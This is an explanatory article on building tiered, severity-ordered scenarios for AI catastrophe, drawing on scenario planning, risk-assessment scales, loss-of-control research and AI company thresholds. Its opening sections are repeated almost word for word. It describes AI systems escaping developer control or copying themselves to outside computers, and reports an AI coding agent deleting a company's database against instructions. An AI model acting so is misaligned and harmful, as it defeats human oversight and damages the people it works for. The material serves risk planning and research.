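# Tiered scenarios for low-probability AI catastrophe: severity levels, assumptions and time frames

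## What is a tiered scenario for AI catastrophe?

A tiered scenario set describes several possible catastrophes in order of severity. For each one, it gives the conditions that must hold for it to happen and the time frame. Planners can use such a set when an AI disaster looks unlikely but too severe to ignore, and nobody can estimate its likelihood or timing with much confidence.

| Tier | Scenario | One of its assumptions | Time frame |
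|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminals steal an AI model and use it to shut down one country's hospital networks | The developer's security fails against a criminal group | Could begin within a year; unfolds over days |
| 2 | A group uses an AI model to help it start an epidemic that kills hundreds of thousands | The model gives help that the group could not get elsewhere | Could begin within three years; unfolds over months |
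| 3 | AI systems act outside human direction, nobody manages to stop them, and millions die | The systems can keep running on computers that their developers do not control | Could begin within ten years; unfolds over weeks or years |

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) use "catastrophic risk" loosely to mean widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order, and they include human extinction. By that standard, tier 1 of the example is not a catastrophe and tier 2 falls somewhat short of one. A planner may still want to include both, because limiting a smaller disaster takes different measures from preventing a larger one.

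The label "low-probability" is best read as a working judgement that could turn out to be wrong. Koessler and Schuett treat AI catastrophe as a low-probability, high-impact event and cite expert surveys in support, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check the opinions these surveys collect. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, point out that an important event may be quite probable without anyone having recognised it.

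### The basic terms

A **scenario** describes a course of events that could happen, such as the stolen model that ends up shutting down hospitals. Planners use scenarios to prepare and do not offer them as predictions. A **forecast** is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and events can prove it wrong. For example, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) reports that in the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was that US national product would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. A scenario cannot be proved wrong in this way, but it can still fail by being incoherent, irrelevant to any decision, or so vivid that readers start to treat it as a forecast.

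A **tier** is one level in a set of scenarios ordered by severity of harm, like each row of the table. The order does not imply anything about likelihood. The tiers are also not stages in a single sequence, so the epidemic in tier 2 does not have to happen before the loss of control in tier 3.

An **assumption** is a statement that must hold for the scenario to occur as described. Wack, who ran scenario planning at Royal Dutch/Shell, describes a 1972 scenario in which oil stayed plentiful until 1985. His team nicknamed it "three miracles" after its assumptions. Explorers had to find very large reserves in every oil province at once; the producing countries had to pump as much as consumers wanted; and no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand could occur, since there would be no spare capacity to meet it. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of the required find in any one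 province. If the provinces were independent, the chance of success in just three of them would be below 3%. Once the team had written the assumptions down, managers could see how much their ordinary business plan took for granted.

A **time frame** is the period a scenario covers. It can mean either the window in which the events could begin or the time they take to unfold, and planners should keep the two meanings separate. In 1973 Wack's team was sure that an oil shock was coming but did not know when, so it wrote two variants in which the shock arrived five and fifteen years late. The team based these figures on the typical time needed to bring a new oil facility into service (five years) and to pay for it (fifteen), not on estimates of when the shock would come.

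**Tail risk** is the risk from outcomes that are improbable but far more harmful than the typical bad outcome. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve. Goodwin and Wright give the example of the stock-market crash of October 1987 (Black Monday), when prices fell by 20 standard deviations from the mean. Under the bell-shaped curve that many financial models assumed, a fall that large should practically never happen in the life of the universe. The models were wrong about the tail because they were based almost entirely on data from ordinary days.

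**Deep uncertainty** is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model, or the list of possible outcomes. In the early 1990s, British experts had to judge how many people would fall ill from eating beef infected with "mad cow disease". They had no earlier outbreak from which to learn how good their judgements were, and Goodwin and Wright note that the experts predicted the later deaths poorly.

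### Known odds, unknown odds and unlisted outcomes

A government can work out how much to spend on protection against an unlikely event if it has a reliable probability, even a tiny one. In Goodwin and Wright's example of the UK national lottery, a player's set of numbers has one chance in 13,983,816 of coming up. Because the odds are known exactly, an insurer or a lottery operator can budget on them without knowing which set will win. Long records make similar but rougher estimates possible for earthquakes and hurricanes worldwide.

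In other cases, people can name the outcome but have no basis for estimating its odds. Goodwin and Wright give the example of the Gulf Stream ceasing to flow within twenty years. Anyone can understand this prediction, and a scientist can describe how it might come true, but there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who puts the probability at 1% will recommend a very different budget from someone who puts it at 0.01%, and neither can use past data to prove the other wrong.

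Some possible outcomes are not on anyone's list. The Hudson Institute, a think tank founded by the strategist Herman Kahn, cautions in *The Use of Scenarios* that future events need not be among those people already know are possible, and that planners should expect to keep being surprised. Planners cannot assign probabilities to these outcomes because nobody has identified them.

AI catastrophe is mostly like the Gulf Stream example: researchers have named many ways it could happen, but they can't learn its frequency by waiting. Koessler and Schuett observe that such events have never happened before and most likely will not happen twice. Some of the danger presumably also comes from outcomes that no one has yet described. A tiered set of scenarios can help with the named outcomes, but only indirectly with the rest, through measures that work against a given level of harm whatever its cause.

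### Where scenario planning came from

The scenario method began in the late 1940s with stories about nuclear war. According to strategy+business, Kahn, then a young defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Millett (2014) explains in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn wanted to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, both desirable and undesirable. Kahn insisted that the stories were hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities in them.

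Businesses adopted the method for another purpose. In the 1960s Shell planned with a system of six-year forecasts, which suited what Wack calls a world of "more of the same". In 1967 Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part in a Hudson Institute exercise, directed by Kahn, on the world up to 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, describes the two worlds the exercise produced, one of harmony and free trade and the other of growing tension, protectionism and state control.

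The first scenarios Shell developed itself did not impress its top managers, who saw no way to use them. Wack concluded that a scenario is useful only if it changes the view of the world on which managers act, so they must find it plausible. Managers reject a set of scenarios if every one seems alien to them, so he thought it essential to include one without surprises, although in his experience such a scenario rarely comes true. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise describes his work as telling plausible stories about how Shell's business environment might develop.

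This scheme used improbable scenarios for contrast. Wack's team wrote "three miracles" to show managers how unlikely their comfortable expectations were, and dropped that branch in 1973. Dropping improbable scenarios is sensible for a company deciding how many refineries to build, but it would be a mistake for someone planning against catastrophe, because the most harmful scenarios may be the ones that look least likely.

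Shell's success is also less clear than its reputation suggests. The 1972 scenarios placed the oil disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had really begun to act on the scenarios in the months after he presented them. *Ghost in a Shell* criticises the hyperbole that followed his articles, and argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence how governments and the public saw the future of oil. The case is decent evidence that scenarios can get a large organisation to discuss an unwelcome future, but we can learn little from it about rare disasters, because Wack considered the oil shock nearly inevitable.

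Goodwin and Wright compared scenario planning with seven forecasting methods for anticipating rare events and found problems with all of them. Participants in a scenario exercise may anchor their stories in current economic conditions and the news, and they may share false beliefs about what causes what. A detailed story can also make people too confident that events will follow it. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) still urges planners to consider high-impact, low-probability events, which suggests that many scenario exercises leave them out.

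### What tiers add

A planner who prepares only for the most likely AI disaster can miss nearly all of the expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years there is a 1-in-10 chance of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people and a 1-in-1,000 chance of one that kills 10 million. The first accident is a hundred times more likely, but its expected toll (probability multiplied by deaths) is 100 deaths, compared with 10,000 for the second.

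I think less severe cases matter as well as the worst one, and that most emergency planners would agree.

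## What is a tiered scenario for AI catastrophe?

A tiered scenario set describes several possible catastrophes in order of severity, with the conditions each would require and the period over which it would happen. People who plan for harm from artificial intelligence can use one when a disaster looks unlikely but too serious to ignore, and nobody can say with much confidence how likely it is or when it would come. The invented example below has three tiers.

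| Tier | Scenario | One of its assumptions | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminals steal an AI model and use it to shut down one country's hospital networks | The developer's security fails against a criminal group | Could begin within a year; unfolds over days |
| 2 | A group uses an AI model to help it start an epidemic that kills hundreds of thousands | The model gives help that the group could not get elsewhere | Could begin within three years; unfolds over months |
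| 3 | AI systems act outside human direction, nobody manages to stop them, and millions die | The systems can keep running on computers that their developers do not control | Could begin within ten years; unfolds over weeks or years |

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses "catastrophic risk" loosely for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order, and includes human extinction. By that standard, tier 1 of the example is not a catastrophe and tier 2 falls somewhat short. A planner may still want to include both tiers, because limiting a smaller disaster requires different measures from preventing a larger one.

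"Low-probability" is a working judgement here and could be wrong. Koessler and Schuett treat AI catastrophe as a low-probability, high-impact event and cite expert surveys in support. But surveys collect opinions, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Goodwin and Wright point out in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that an important event may be quite probable without anyone having recognised it.

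### The basic terms

A **scenario** describes a course of events that could happen, and planners use it to prepare, not to predict. One example is the theft of an AI model that ends with hospitals offline. A **forecast** is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and events can prove it wrong. Wack (1985) gives an example in *Scenarios*. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was for US national product to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. Events can't prove a scenario wrong in this way, but a scenario can be incoherent, irrelevant to any decision, or so vivid that readers start to treat it as a forecast.

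A **tier** is one level in a set of scenarios ordered by severity of harm, not by likelihood. Each row of the table is a tier. The tiers are separate scenarios, so the epidemic in tier 2 does not have to happen before the loss of control in tier 3.

An **assumption** is a statement that must hold for the scenario to occur as described. Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, describes a 1972 scenario in which oil stayed plentiful until 1985. His team nicknamed it "three miracles" after its three assumptions: explorers had to find very large reserves in every oil province at once; the producing countries had to pump as much as consumers wanted; and there could be no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to meet it. Shell's exploration staff gave the first miracle a 30% chance in each province. If the provinces were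 independent, the chance of it happening in just three of them would be below 3%. Once the team had written down the assumptions, managers could see how much their ordinary business plan took for granted.

A **time frame** is the period a scenario covers. The term can mean either the window in which the events could begin or the time they take to unfold, and planners should keep these meanings separate. In 1973 Wack's team was sure that an oil shock was coming but did not know when, so it wrote one variant in which the shock arrived five years late and another in which it arrived fifteen years late. The delays were based on the typical time needed to bring a new oil facility into service (five years) and to pay for it (fifteen years), not on estimates of when the shock would come.

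**Tail risk** is the risk from outcomes that are improbable but far more harmful than the typical bad outcome. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve. Goodwin and Wright give the example of Black Monday, the stock-market crash of October 1987, when the fall in prices was 20 standard deviations from the mean. Under the bell-shaped curve that many financial models assumed, a fall that large should not happen even once in the lifetime of the universe. The models were wrong about the tail because they were based almost entirely on data from ordinary days.

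**Deep uncertainty** is when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model, or the list of possible outcomes. For example, in the early 1990s experts had to judge how many people would fall ill from eating beef infected with "mad cow disease". The event was new, so they had no earlier outbreak to test their judgement against, and Goodwin and Wright note that the experts predicted the later deaths poorly.

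### Known odds, unknown odds and unlisted outcomes

A government can work out how much to spend on protection against an unlikely event if it has a reliable probability, even a tiny one. In the UK national lottery, as Goodwin and Wright describe it, a player's set of numbers has one chance in 13,983,816 of coming up. The operator cannot predict which set will win, but it can calculate the exact odds and budget on them. Long records also allow rougher estimates of the yearly number of earthquakes and hurricanes worldwide.

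In other cases, people can name the outcome but have no basis for estimating its odds. Goodwin and Wright's example is the statement that the Gulf Stream will stop flowing within twenty years. A scientist can describe how this might happen, but there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who puts the probability at 1% will recommend a very different budget from someone who puts it at 0.01%, and neither can use past events to prove the other wrong.

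Some outcomes are not on anyone's list. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, the think tank that the American strategist Herman Kahn founded, cautions that the future may bring events beyond those that people already know to be possible. Nobody can assign a probability to an outcome that has not been identified.

The danger of AI catastrophe lies mostly in outcomes that researchers can name but whose frequency they can't learn from experience. Researchers have described many such outcomes, and Koessler and Schuett observe that these events have never happened before and most likely will not happen twice. Some of the danger presumably also lies in outcomes that no one has yet described. A tiered set of scenarios deals with the named outcomes. It helps with the others only indirectly, through measures that work against a certain level of harm whatever its cause.

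### Where scenario planning came from

The scenario method began with stories about nuclear war. According to strategy+business, Kahn started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, when he was a young defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Millett (2014) writes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn used them to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some desirable and some not. Kahn insisted that the stories were hypothetical and saw no need for probabilities in them.

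Businesses adopted the method for another purpose. In the 1960s Shell planned with a system of six-year forecasts, which suited what Wack calls a world of "more of the same". In 1967 Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part in an exercise on the world up to 2000, which Kahn directed at the Hudson Institute. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, describes the two worlds the participants imagined, one of harmony and free trade and the other of growing tension, protectionism and state control.

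Shell's top managers could see no way to act on the first scenarios that Wack's team gave them. Wack concluded that a scenario is useful only if it changes the view of the world that managers act on, so it also has to be plausible to them. Managers reject a set of scenarios if all of them seem alien, so he thought it essential to include one without surprises, although in his experience such a scenario rarely comes true. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise describes his work as telling plausible stories about how Shell's business environment might develop.

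This scheme used improbable scenarios for contrast. Wack's team used "three miracles" to show managers how unlikely their comfortable expectations were, then dropped that branch from the set in 1973. Dropping improbable scenarios is sensible for a company deciding how many refineries to build, but it would be a mistake for someone planning against catastrophe, because the most harmful scenarios may be the ones that look least likely.

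Shell's success is also less clear than its reputation suggests. The main 1972 scenarios placed the oil disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on those scenarios in the months after he presented them. *Ghost in a Shell* criticises the hyperbole that followed his articles and argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence how governments and the public saw the future of oil. The case is decent evidence that scenarios can get a large organisation to discuss an unwelcome future. But Wack considered the oil shock nearly inevitable, so the case is poor evidence about using scenarios for rare disasters.

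Goodwin and Wright compared scenario planning with seven forecasting methods for rare events and found problems with all of them. Participants in a scenario exercise may anchor their stories in current economic conditions and recent news, and they may share false beliefs about what causes what. A detailed story can also make people too confident that events will follow it. In April 2026, The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* was still urging planners to add high-impact, low-probability events to their work, which suggests that many exercises leave them out.

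### What tiers add

A planner who prepares only for the most likely disaster can miss nearly all of the expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years there is a 1-in-10 chance of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people and a 1-in-1,000 chance of one that kills 10 million. The smaller accident is a hundred times more likely, but its expected toll (probability multiplied by deaths) is 100, compared with 10,000 for the larger one.

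Planning only for the worst case is poor preparation for smaller incidents. If the only scenario considered ends in human extinction, there is no aftermath to plan for, and all the effort goes into prevention. But an attack on hospital networks calls for paper records, backup systems and a list of people to telephone, and planners would not think of these by considering only extinction. Measures fit for the worst case, such as shutting down every large AI system, may also be so drastic that no government would take them in response to a smaller incident.

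With several tiers, a planner can give each level of harm its own response and spot measures that serve more than one. For instance, better security around a model makes it harder for criminals to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Extra tiers also add work. At Shell's French company, Wack found that four scenarios, each as detailed as a normal plan, would almost quadruple the workload, and he later judged that the six scenarios of 1972 had been far too many.

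### The advice to AI companies in 2023

Koessler and Schuett come close to asking AI developers for a set of tiered scenarios. They address "AGI companies", firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic whose stated goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or outperforms humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They gathered more than 100 risk assessment techniques from the international standard IEC 31010 and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. After excluding, among others, techniques that neglect tail risks and those that cover only a company's own business risks, they were left with ten, including scenario analysis.

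Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies write scenarios for different time frames, from the next few months to several years, as well as for emergencies, with a focus on catastrophic risk. Participants start with a small number of driving forces, which are key events or trends such as a technical breakthrough, new regulation or a change in relations between the United States and China. They combine these into consistent futures and write a story for each. They then discuss what risks each future creates or worsens, and what to do about them. For emergencies, they start instead from a list of worst cases, such as someone leaking a model, a test revealing that a model is highly aware of its own situation, or a model "escaping" into the internet. A company can also watch whether events keep matching a scenario and treat that as a warning.

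A tiered set of scenarios in effect combines this procedure with the risk matrix, another of the ten techniques, which sorts risks by consequence and likelihood. The procedure alone does not include ordering the scenarios by severity.

Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that there is little evidence that scenarios developed in this way actually occur. This objection is weaker for rare disasters, since a scenario with a 1-in-1,000 chance will almost always fail to occur, however well it was developed. They also object that the method gives no guidance on how to choose and combine the driving forces, so the result depends largely on what the participants happen to know. This is harder to answer, because two competent teams could produce quite different sets of scenarios, with no agreed way to tell which is better. Koessler and Schuett therefore rate scenario analysis as "recommended" and reserve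 "strongly recommended" for classifications of risk, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their forecasts over several anonymous rounds. They do not think all ten techniques together are sufficient, because companies also need to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

### A practice without a standard

There is no standard format for tiered AI scenarios. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a voluntary framework for AI risk in January 2023, and while preparing it had stressed the need to manage low-probability, high-consequence effects. But Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, found that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They drafted some guidance of their own, adapting a scale from an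 older NIST publication to rate the size of a harm. Writers of tiered scenarios likewise have to borrow. They use scenario planning for the storytelling, risk assessment for the severity levels, insurance for ways of handling rare large losses, and emergency planning for the response.

Without shared standards, scenarios are hard to compare, even in fields where they are routine. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Wade and colleagues of the climate scenarios in public reports from 24 major Australian companies. Most of the companies gave limited detail on their methods and assumptions. They also used such different data and temperature projections that investors could hardly compare one firm with another, and firms could choose scenarios that made them look good. If two AI developers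 each published a set of tiered scenarios today, readers would have the same difficulty, and would first have to work out whether "tier 2" meant the same amount of harm in both.

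## What should the tiers measure?

Readers can agree on what "tier 2" means only if the writers of a scenario set choose a unit of harm and state where each tier begins. Deaths and money are the obvious units, but writers can also grade harm by how far it spreads and how hard it is to stop. AI developers mostly grade their models' abilities rather than harm.

### Deaths, money, reach and persistence

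Deaths are the easiest unit to defend because nearly everyone agrees that they matter, and planners can use them to compare an imagined AI disaster with real wars and epidemics. But a death count misses many serious harms. An attack that closed a country's banks for a month might kill few people and still be a national disaster, and a group that used AI to seize power permanently might not need to kill many people.

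Money captures more kinds of harm, but the total depends heavily on what people count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported losses of only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The global estimate includes spending on defence and leaves out stolen intellectual property, while the FBI figure covers only losses reported to one American agency. A dollar scale also tends to rank a disaster in a rich country above one that kills just as many people in a poor country, because property is worth more and wages are higher in the rich country.

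Analysts can convert deaths into dollars using the "value of a statistical life", the amount a government assigns to each death avoided when it evaluates safety spending. Anterola and colleagues measure biological attacks in casualties instead of dollars because people can dispute the conversion rate.

Geographic reach is mostly useful for working out who has to respond. It is not a reliable measure of severity, since a minor software fault can cross ten borders in an hour and a terrible epidemic can stay inside one country. Reach therefore works better as an additional test than as the main scale. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses it this way. One of its routes to international escalation requires both a severity of level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") and harm that spreads across borders.

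Persistence is how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun. Reversibility is whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with falling dominoes, where stopping the fall does not stand the fallen pieces back up. Both matter for planning, because a power cut that engineers can end in a day requires different preparations from one that an AI system keeps causing.

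Writers could rate every kind of harm separately. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses MIT data in which each incident is rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. These ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and adding the ratings together is not meaningful. Separate ratings preserve detail but do not give the single ranking that a tiered set needs. A reasonable rule is to grade scenarios by deaths, or by financial loss when few people die, and to note reach and persistence beside the tier.

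### Six levels of harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a ready-made scale of six Harm Severity Levels. The scale is part of a spreadsheet workbook for applying probabilistic risk assessment to AI. In this method, which comes from nuclear power and aerospace, engineers trace the chains of events that could end in an accident, then estimate how likely and how harmful each chain is.

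| Level | Name | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

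The full scale also covers lost jobs, environmental damage, social disruption and conflict between states. The death figures come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. Level 1 ends at 21 deaths. Multiplying that by 34 gives 714, and multiplying in turn by 55, 89 and 144 gives 39,270, about 3.5 million and about 503 million. Wisakanto and colleagues then rounded the results. They wanted each multiplier to be larger than the last because harm from AI can cascade through society, and they chose the starting point to give levels of practical sizes. The cut-offs are therefore a convention, and another team could defend different ones.

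Two of the scale's published figures look like mistakes. The scale values a death at $10 million at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, and at that rate level 4 should begin at $400 billion, not $40 billion as printed. An assessor who follows the table would rate a $50 billion loss one level too high. The threshold for people losing their jobs for a year is also 12 million at level 4 but only 15,000 at level 5.

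Assessors rate likelihood separately, in bands that shrink by a factor of ten. Likelihood Level 8 runs from certainty down to 1 in 10, and Level 1 runs from 1 in 10 million down to 1 in 100 million. Level 0 is for anything rarer than 1 in a trillion, which leaves a gap between Levels 0 and 1. Each rating applies to a stated period, such as one year or five.

The assessors rate a scenario by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. In an invented example, there is a 1-in-2 chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 1-in-100 chance that someone misuses the ability if the model has it, and a 1-in-10 chance that the misuse causes the harm described. The whole scenario then has a 1-in-2,000 chance, which falls in Likelihood Level 5.

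For every scenario, assessors also keep a log of their main assumptions, the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, and how far the ratings would change if a critical assumption were wrong. The log includes assumptions about the AI system, such as that it has no direct internet access. If someone later connects it, a reader can find and redo the ratings that relied on this assumption. When team members disagree widely, they compare their assumptions and keep the highest estimate that still has support after the discussion.

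This is good practice, but it doesn't make the ratings objective. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates for unprecedented events may not be perfectly reproducible, and they leave consistency between assessors for future studies to examine. The workbook they describe was an early version that users had only begun to test.

### Why severity and likelihood need separate labels

At the end of an assessment, the workbook combines the two ratings into a single Risk Level from 0 to 9. Risk Level 4 includes a scenario that kills at least one person and has at least a 1 in 10 chance of happening. It also includes a scenario that kills at least 3.5 million people and has a chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million.

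This is defensible as a ranking of expected harm. A 1-in-10 chance of one death gives an expected toll of 0.1 deaths, and a 1-in-10-million chance of 3.5 million deaths gives 0.35 deaths. But someone preparing a response learns almost nothing from the number 4. A local ambulance service can deal with one death, whereas 3.5 million would overwhelm the health service of almost any country.

A combined label also changes when opinions about likelihood change, even if the scenario stays the same. If two experts agree that a certain AI-assisted epidemic would kill 5 million people, but one puts the chance at 1 in 50 and the other at 1 in 50,000, the first expert's rating is Risk Level 8 and the second's is 6. Disagreements of this size are normal for events that have never happened. If the tiers depended on likelihood, scenarios and the plans attached to them would keep moving between tiers.

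The workbook's other outputs show severity and likelihood separately, and Wisakanto and colleagues tell readers to consult them alongside the summary. A tiered set of scenarios should also separate the two, with tiers that measure only severity and a separate column for any probability.

### Three degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and are hard or impossible to stop. People have used the phrase for everything from a disobedient coding tool to human extinction. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI, tried to find out how large an event researchers mean by the phrase.

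They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that narrated a chain of events or argued in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the International AI Safety Report. They then looked for a published cost estimate for a similar disaster or made a rough calculation of their own, but only 12 scenarios had enough detail for this. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The other eight are two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

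Stix and colleagues wanted to plot the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence. They used economic impact to stand in for both. They argue that disasters cost more when they hurt more people more badly, as studies of hurricanes, wars and pandemics suggest. They also argue that harm that is harder to interrupt lasts longer and so costs more, citing evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions.

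The graph uses the same dollar cost to score both severity and persistence, so a scenario's two scores are always equal. It therefore cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief, or one that is mild but unstoppable.

The axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, with $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

On this scale a loss of $1.4 billion already scores 62. Stix and colleagues used that amount as the boundary between their first two degrees:

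- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, with losses below $1.4 billion. They give the example of an AI coding system that wiped a company's database after people had told it to change nothing. None of the 12 scenarios falls here.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
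- **Strict loss of control** covers permanent harm of the greatest possible severity, such as extinction. The remaining four fall here.

The $1.4 billion comes from the 2011 US Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set the threshold for a national-level event. The threshold was $100 million in direct losses for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. The choice didn't affect their results, because the least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion.

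They intend all the boundaries to be approximate, and they call the upper one illustrative because they found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe. They used the severity figure for persistence partly because the scenarios included so little information about how long the harm would last. They also acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They suggest that later work could measure health or wellbeing instead of money. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of their findings, also describes the degrees as approximate.

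The three degrees help stop arguments in which one person means a deleted database and the other means extinction. They are too coarse for emergency planning, because the middle degree runs from a $1.4 billion loss to a war or pandemic that costs trillions. Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide that degree.

### Where the law draws the line

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a much lower threshold for catastrophe than most researchers do. Anterola and colleagues summarise the two laws as requiring developers to mitigate risks that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

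Fifty deaths and $1 billion both fall in Harm Severity Level 2, "tragic". Koessler and Schuett's example of a catastrophe, several million deaths, falls in level 5, and the "catastrophic" level in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts above 1 million deaths. The same word can thus refer to death tolls that differ by a factor of tens of thousands. Legislators have good reason to set a low threshold, because they are deciding which risks a company has to manage at all. But almost every scenario in a set about AI catastrophe would exceed that threshold, so it can mark the bottom of the set but would do little to separate the tiers.

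### Why AI capability is a poor measure of severity

AI developers rely on capability thresholds, which are preset levels of AI ability at which stronger safeguards are due. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for the resulting promises, in which a company agrees to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain level.

The levels differ a lot between companies. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three developers in July 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws. One way to reach "Critical" is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind has a single level, for models that add expected harm "at severe scale", which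 it does not quantify. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, although *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that a separate Anthropic document describes risk tiers for cyber offences.

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes how much harm would follow. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anterola and colleagues give an example from April 2026, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as "High" and introduced the safeguards it had promised. Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no cyber commitment at Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold. A company can restrict a model without such a commitment,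 but outsiders then have nothing to hold it to.

Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that any model should trigger stronger safeguards once its success rate on this simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. They test this with the lower end of a confidence interval, which is meant to keep a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards. However, the lower end of the interval they chose is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so one success would be enough.

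The three companies agree more closely on biological weapons, at least at the lower level. All describe roughly the same danger, a model that helps people with limited expertise or resources make known weapons. But Anthropic found its own wording too vague to judge with confidence whether Claude Opus 4.7 had reached that level.

Even a precise capability threshold would be the wrong basis for tiers. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from misuse as follows:

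expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

A severity tier corresponds to the last term, harm per success. In the main calculation, more capable AI makes harm more frequent by increasing the number of attempts and, for some kinds of attacker, the chance of success, but the harm per success stays the same. A more capable AI could also make individual attacks worse, but capability alone does not determine the damage. The same AI system is more dangerous if anyone can download and modify it than if only vetted customers can use it.

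In a tiered set, a capability level therefore belongs among the assumptions. The hospital scenario requires a model that can carry out a full network attack without human help, and a far worse scenario could require the same capability.

| Scale | Source for the figures | What it measures | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm Severity Levels | Wisakanto and colleagues | Deaths, damage and other harms | 1; 20; 700; 40,000; 3.5 million; 500 million deaths |
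| Degrees of loss of control | Stix and colleagues | Economic loss, in place of severity and persistence | $1.4 billion; existential catastrophe |
| US Strategic National Risk Assessment | Stix and colleagues | Direct economic loss | $100 million for several hazards; $1 billion for cyberattacks on data |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Anterola and colleagues | Deaths and serious injuries, or damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
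| OpenAI's cyber levels | Anterola and colleagues | What the model can do | "High"; "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind's cyber level | Anterola and colleagues | Harm that the model adds | "Severe scale", with no figure |

### One hazard at several intensities

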